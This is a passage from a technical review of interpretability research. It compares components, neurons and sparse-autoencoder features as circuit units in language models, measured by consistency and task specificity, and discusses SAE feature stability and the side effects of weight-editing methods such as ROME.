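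Evidence that models share an *algorithm* is stronger, but it depends on how detailed the description of the algorithm is. "Find the repeated name, then copy the other one" fits GPT-2, CPM and the Pythia models. A description that also includes which type of head carries the signal, and how much the model depends on it, does not fit all three models in Xu's comparison. Most of the evidence also comes from IOI, a task for which researchers knew in advance what to look for.

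Two models could both show the trade-off between consistency and specificity even if they had no parts in common. The direct evidence on whether it recurs is Li and Subramani's own comparison of five models. Two of these are further-trained versions of two others, so the comparison amounts to three independent cases. Neurons have low consistency in all three. Based on the published circuit sizes, the neurons that recur on at least half of a task's prompts could make up at most 30% of a per-example circuit in Gemma 2 2B or Llama-3.2-3B, and at most 14% in Qwen3-4B. All three models have 2 to 4 billion parameters and ordinary MLP blocks. The analysis of OLMo-2-1B checkpoints tracked components but not neurons.

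Xu's results suggest a limit to the other half of the trade-off, that components are not task-specific. Removing Pythia's previous-token heads lowered performance by 82 points on IOI and 6 on variable binding, but did not lower it on Greater-Than. The groups Xu removed contain a few heads and no MLP blocks, whereas Li and Subramani's component-level circuits contain many of both. A small set of heads can evidently be specific to some tasks, so the lack of specificity may be a property of large circuits with many MLP blocks more than of components in general.

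## Why coarse and fine units give opposite results, and which to use

Li and Subramani measure specificity with the *specificity gap*, which is the accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own circuit, minus the average loss when they ablate the circuits of the other five tasks. With EAP-IG, the mean gap is 0.7 percentage points for component-level circuits and 29.4 points for neuron-level circuits. The two differ partly because one MLP block contains thousands of neurons.

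### Two tasks in one block

The following illustration uses invented tasks and a block of 8,192 neurons, the size of those in Llama-3.2-3B. Suppose that each task uses a random 0.1% of the neurons, and that a task uses the block if it uses at least one of them. The probability that a given task uses the block is

1 − 0.999⁸¹⁹² ≈ 0.9997

so two tasks both use it with a probability above 99.9%. Each task uses about eight neurons, but the expected number in common is only 0.008. The Jaccard index of their neurons is about 0.0005, or 0.05%.

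Comparing the tasks by block would show that they share one, but comparing them by neuron would show no overlap. Ablation would support both results. Removing the block takes out the neurons of both tasks and harms both, but removing the first task's eight neurons almost always leaves the second task intact.

The same numbers apply if we compare two prompts from one task instead of two tasks. The block then recurs on nearly every prompt, even if no single neuron does. Coarse units can therefore look both consistent and unspecific for the same reason, regardless of what happens inside them.

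Real circuits differ from this illustration in two ways. A search ranks blocks by score, so a block with only a few useful neurons may miss the cut-off. Neurons also do not recur at random, since thousands appear on at least half of the CopyColors prompts. The effect also depends on how many neurons each task needs. If each task used 0.01% of them, two tasks would both use the block only 31% of the time.

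### Packed features or reusable machinery

Li and Subramani's suggestion that one block does separate work for different tasks relies on *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. They cite 2022 work by Elhage and colleagues that observed this. Superposition is possible because feature directions don't have to be exactly perpendicular. In two dimensions, three directions 120 degrees apart can each represent a feature. Reading one also picks up −0.5 times the value of each of the others, but this does little harm if the features are rarely active together. In the 3,072 dimensions of Llama-3.2-3B's residual stream, the cosine between two random directions is typically only about 0.02, so many more features can fit.

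Superposition may also explain some of the results for neurons. If the model spreads a feature over many neurons, each neuron gets a modest score, which would make neuron-level circuits less consistent. Removing a neuron from one task's circuit may also reduce performance on another task whose features use the same neuron.

Li and Subramani also discuss the rival view that the shared components are mechanisms the model really reuses across tasks. This reuse could help explain how models learn a new task from examples in the prompt. If this view is right, it was a mistake to expect a separate circuit for every task, and the shared components are worth studying for their own sake.

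If a shared block does separate work for addition and names, removing its addition neurons should not harm performance on the names task. If it does one general job, the same neurons should matter to both tasks. The low overlap between the tasks' neuron-level circuits favours separate work, but a general operation that used different neurons for different inputs would also produce low overlap. Neurons also change from prompt to prompt within a task, where the job is presumably the same.

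Reuse seems the more natural explanation for at least one of the shared heads, L15H18 in Llama-3.2-3B. This head attends to whichever words or numbers a task depends on, which looks like one operation applied to different content.

### Separating the size of a unit from its type

A neuron-level circuit might be more specific than a component-level one because its units are smaller, or because it leaves out heads that every task needs.

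A control would build circuits from whole MLP blocks only, with the heads left running as they are in the neuron-level experiments:

1. In Llama-3.2-3B, keep the three highest-scoring MLP blocks for each prompt. This is about 10% of the 28 blocks, so K is roughly the same as for neurons.
2. Calculate Reuse at P = 50%. Random choices would put each block in only 11% of the circuits, so chance would give a score of zero.
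3. Measure the specificity gap, and compare it with the gap for random sets of the same number of blocks.

If these circuits are consistent but not specific, unit size is enough to explain the trade-off. If they are specific, the heads or the larger number of blocks in the original circuits must have hidden that specificity. Researchers could then divide each block into random groups of 8, 64 or 512 neurons to find the size at which specificity disappears. This would need no new search, because a group's EAP-IG score is the sum of its neurons' scores.

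Some of Li and Subramani's published figures come close to such a control, though not by design. At K = 5%, the EAP-IG task circuits in Gemma 2 2B each consist of about 11 MLP blocks and no other units. The circuits of two tasks share about seven blocks on average, for a Jaccard index of nearly 0.5, compared with 0.27 for random sets of 11 blocks. Overlap therefore stays high without any attention heads, which suggests that the size of the units matters. Addition is an exception, since its circuit shares only about four blocks on average with the circuit for another task, no more than expected by chance. Whole blocks can evidently distinguish some tasks when the circuits are small enough.

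Whether the units are heads or blocks may also matter. At K = 10%, Gemma 2 2B has a specificity gap of 0.4 points with EAP-IG and 13.1 with RelP, which selects more heads and fewer blocks. But the EAP-IG circuits contain about 22 of the 26 blocks, and removing that many probably leaves the model unable to do any task, which pushes the gap towards zero. RelP circuits in the Llama and Qwen models also contain many heads, yet their gaps are within about a point of zero. A block-only control with small circuits would be much easier to interpret than these comparisons.

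### SAE features as another fine unit

Li and Subramani also tested whether features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could be both consistent and specific. For Gemma 2 2B, they used one SAE for the residual stream after each of the 26 layers, with about 16,000 features per SAE. They ablated a feature by setting its activation to zero and left the SAE's error term in place.

The table gives the results with EAP-IG at K = 10% and P = 50%. Here the specificity gap is a percentage of each task's original accuracy.

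| | Components | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean Reuse | Over 90% | 9.4% | 17.3% |
| Mean specificity gap | −0.2% | 29.7% | 28.3% |
| Mean size of a task circuit | About 23 | 2,242 | 226 |

Features are about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent. Most of the gain in consistency comes from Addition, where Reuse is 4% for neurons and 41% for features. Over the other five tasks, Reuse averages about 10% for neurons and 13% for features. At P = 75%, feature Reuse is at most 8.4% on every task.

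The tenfold difference in circuit size is less impressive than it appears, because K means something different for features. A feature gets a score only if its activation differs between the clean and corrupted prompts, which is true of 10,700 to 31,100 features per prompt. Li and Subramani keep 10% of these, or roughly 1,100 to 3,100 features, compared with about 24,000 neurons. Feature circuits are therefore much smaller even before they look for recurring units.

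These features also describe the residual stream, which contains everything earlier heads and blocks have written, so unlike neurons they can represent information that attention has moved. Features and neurons still give similar results, which is some evidence that leaving out attention does not cause the trade-off. However, the SAE error may contain task information that survives the ablation, so the features' true contribution could be larger.

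To check whether the number of features matters, Li and Subramani tried SAEs four times as wide on the three tasks with the highest Reuse. The circuits did not become more consistent, as Reuse stayed the same on CopyColors and IOI and fell slightly on Addition. They did not run this check on the three tasks with the lowest consistency.

### The shared features in IOI

On IOI, 256 features recur on at least half the prompts, but removing all of them leaves accuracy at 100%. Removing each prompt's own top 10% of features lowers the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, making that name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between prompts.

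The selecting features would be expected to vary between prompts if they represent particular names, since a feature for "John" can't help with a prompt about Mary and Daniel. But the two ablations differ greatly in size, since a prompt's own circuit contains over a thousand features. The search also chose those features for their effect on the correct name, so removing them should cause a large drop. A fairer test would remove the same number of features taken from another prompt with the same template but different names.

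The shared features also can't encode only the fixed wording. The corrupted prompt has the same template, so a feature that responded to the wording alone would score zero. Perhaps some of the 256 features represent where the repeated name first occurs in the sentence. This would fit Franco and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 small has separate circuit families for the two name orders.

### Features that change with the dictionary

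Two known faults in SAEs could make feature circuits look less consistent than the model is. In *feature splitting*, a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones. Suppose a single "colour word" feature appears on every prompt. If five equally common features for individual colours replace it, each appears on only 20% of the prompts, so none counts towards Reuse at P = 50%. In *feature absorption*, a narrow feature activates in place of a broad one on some inputs where the broad one should be active. *C²R* proposes a training penalty on similar features that activate together, which reportedly reduces both faults without worsening reconstruction.

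The features also depend on the random seed used to train the SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their seed. For a dictionary of 131,000 features on one MLP block in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features the model really uses. Li and Subramani give feature consistency as one reason for preferring neurons, and cite a 2026 paper by Song and colleagues that urges the field to prioritize consistency.

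A larger set of repeated runs shows that the instability is uneven. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2. They counted a feature as found again if another SAE had a feature whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it, and calculated

reappearance rate = other SAEs with a match / 95

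They called a feature stable if its rate was at least 95% and unstable if the rate was at most 5%. The table compares three kinds of SAE at similar sparsity. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest features at each token, while JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
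| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

Li and Subramani's experiment uses JumpReLU SAEs. If these behave like those trained on GPT-2, most of the features in a circuit would reappear in a new SAE, but a sizeable minority would not reliably reappear. The much lower figure of 30% for Llama comes from a larger model and a dictionary eight times as big, so it may be a better guide to what happens with large dictionaries.

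Unstable features tend to respond to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation. Removing them damaged GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when four times as many were removed to compensate for their lower activity. The space they spanned together was still similar from one SAE to the next, although their individual directions were not, so they were not simply noise. For these features, a small subspace may be a better circuit unit than any single direction.

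An SAE feature can be easy to interpret and still not reappear when the training is repeated, so interpretability can't replace retraining as a test of stability. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and some features still received convincing automatic explanations, although few of them were stable. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports better consistency between runs after constraining the relation between each feature's encoder and decoder directions.

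### Choosing a unit

No unit tested so far is both consistent and specific, so the choice depends on what the researcher wants to learn.

| Purpose | Suitable unit | What to report with the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Find which layers and heads a task needs | Components | Numbers of heads and MLP blocks, overlap expected by chance, and results for an unrelated task |
| Explain how information moves between tokens | Attention heads at particular tokens, with edges | The role of each head and the results of direct patching |
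| Find parts that matter more to one task than to others | Neurons | Reuse at several thresholds, and the fact that the search excludes attention |
| Explain the answer to one prompt | Neurons or SAE features | How many of the units recur on similar prompts |
| Describe what a model represents in words | SAE features | Dictionary size, unexplained variance and the share of features found again in a second SAE |

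For most studies of a whole task, it is sensible to start with components and then search the neurons inside the blocks that matter. Heads need a separate search. SAE features are harder to justify unless someone needs to interpret them, since they take more work to obtain and did little better than neurons here. They are also awkward for studying training because, as Arora and colleagues note, researchers have to adapt or retrain the SAE as the model changes.

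Comparisons between units should match circuits on how much performance they recover as well as on K, because 10% of the components and 10% of the neurons can account for very different shares of a model's performance. Instead of fixing K, a researcher could find the smallest circuit of each type that recovers, say, 85% of performance, and then compare consistency and specificity. This would show whether coarse units are less specific even when the circuits recover the same share of performance.

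### Editing a model through its circuits

The choice of unit has practical consequences for *model editing*, which changes a model's weights to correct a fact or remove a behaviour. A well-known method, ROME, alters the down projection D of one MLP block by adding a matrix of rank one:

new output = Dh + u(v · h)

Here h is the vector of neuron activations, and u and v are vectors chosen to change the target fact. Every prompt passes through the same matrix, so the edit affects any prompt for which v · h is not zero. If v · h is 2 on the target prompt and 0.1 on an unrelated one, the unrelated prompt receives 5% of the intended change.

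Li and Subramani argue that if many tasks use the same matrix, editing it may affect all of them. They also cite earlier evidence that circuits are a poor basis for editing. In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that locating a fact by causal experiments does not straightforwardly show how to edit it, and Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues found that edits can have low specificity.

Newer studies show that the side effects can be hard to notice. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) examined a model edited with ROME on target facts that included Tirana, the capital of Albania. Tests that compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" showed almost no change. But in longer answers, the edited model often drifted to the politics of Albania or the USSR, described entertainers as political figures, and was more likely to justify harm.

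The damage also varies between methods. *MedKIT* (2026) tested ways of adding medical knowledge to models. Two methods that rewrite weights, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, caused large errors in neighbouring facts and weakened general abilities. Methods that add to the model without changing its original weights largely preserved the neighbouring facts. But better weight edits may be possible. *FisherEdit* (2026) penalises changes likely to cause collateral damage. After 1,000 edits, the model's perplexity on ordinary text (a measure of prediction error) was 11.11, up from 10.83 after 200. AlphaEdit and two other methods caused larger increases, although this comparison comes from FisherEdit's developers.

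None of these results shows that shared circuits cause the side effects, because the studies did not check whether the edited weights belonged to a shared core. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a different explanation. Activations vary little along some directions, so a small edit can overwhelm the signal there. If the normal variation is 0.01, a change of 0.05 is five times as large, but the same change would be negligible where the variation is 10. This could happen even in a block that served only one task.

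Anyone who edits a circuit should therefore test much more than the target behaviour. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out a useful protocol that checks other prompts that need the same answer, next-word probabilities for random text, and general benchmarks, and repeats these checks as edits accumulate. Tests on a fixed list of related facts are not enough because they can't reveal which other facts an update corrupts, as *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) points out. Testing longer free-form answers would also help catch the kind of drift that followed the Tirana edit.

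Li and Subramani's results apply less directly to *activation steering*, which adds or removes a direction in the activations while the model runs, because a direction can be more selective than a whole component. Neurons also allow narrow interventions, but their consistency is low. A neuron that controls the answer on one prompt may have little effect on the next, so success on a few examples is weak evidence that the intervention works across the task. Ablation results don't remove this concern, because breaking a behaviour is easier than changing it predictably. Before relying on such an intervention, a researcher would need to show that it has the intended effect on new prompts with different wording.
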